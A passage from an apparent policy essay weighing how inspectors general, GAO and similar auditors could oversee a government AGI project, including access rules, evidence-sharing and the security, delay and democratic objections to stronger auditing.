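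The office can enter an agency's premises, inspect its records without waiting for a complaint, and compel people to answer questions under oath. They cannot refuse by citing secrecy laws. A serving official therefore could not simply decline an interview the way Pete Hegseth did in the Signal inquiry. The inspector-general's public annual report may omit secret material, but the leader of the opposition receives the full version.

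In 2012 the office published a long report on Mamdouh Habib, an Australian whom foreign governments had detained between 2001 and 2005. The office had enough access to reconstruct what Australian agencies had done, but its report came years too late to affect his detention. The inspector-general's recommendations aren't binding. The inspector-general also can't investigate a minister's actions except where necessary to review an agency, which would be a serious limit if a minister ran an AGI project.

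Congress could copy the access rules and the consultation with the opposition, but probably not the protection from removal if the President appoints the officer.

| Body | Protection from the President | Can it stop the project? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Strong, because only Congress can remove its head | No | Poor access to intelligence work |
| Nuclear safety board | Fixed terms, probably weak after *Slaughter* | No | Vacancies |
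| Australian inspector-general | Removal from office only on limited grounds | No | Little reach over ministers |

Congress could also use these bodies together. An inspector general could work inside the project every day and automatically send GAO a sealed copy of the test logs and draft findings. If the President then dismissed the inspector general, the evidence would already be with an official the President could not dismiss. The project would have to accept a second secure site, which spies could also target.

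### The case against a stronger auditor

A government project would have good security reasons to limit access. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study suggesting that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help. An audit report could also reveal how to build a better model. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

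These risks justify requiring auditors to work on the project's own machines and limiting what they publish, but not excluding them altogether, because weak security inside the project is one of the things they would look for.

Audits would also delay the project, because each request takes an engineer away from other work. In a race with a rival country, a few weeks could seem important. Auditors who only observe tests and read logs would cause little delay, while an inspector general with the power to halt training would cause much more. Sinnar recommends only modest increases in inspectors general's powers, since she thinks they criticize agencies freely partly because they can't enforce their recommendations.

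The democratic objection is that voters elect a President, not an inspector general, to make decisions about national security. According to Check and Radsan, CIA officers complained that Helgerson's office had stopped judging impartially and begun a "crusade" against people who worked on controversial programs. An auditor who believed AGI was too dangerous to build could do the same by treating every minor error as a reason to stop the project.

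Fox makes nearly the opposite complaint. He told Congress that inspectors general have been too passive for decades, and that the gaps they left led to substitutes such as the Department of Government Efficiency. If a project's auditors miss obvious problems, a President may send in people who are less independent and know less about the work.

The democratic objection is strongest against a board that could block the project, since a few experts could overrule both the President and public opinion. It is much weaker against an auditor who only reports, because Congress is also elected and needs facts to do its job. Congress could leave the final decision with the President but require him to sign any order to proceed against the auditor's written warning, much as he must already sign a finding before the CIA carries out a covert action. Having signed the order, he could not later claim that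 he had not been warned.
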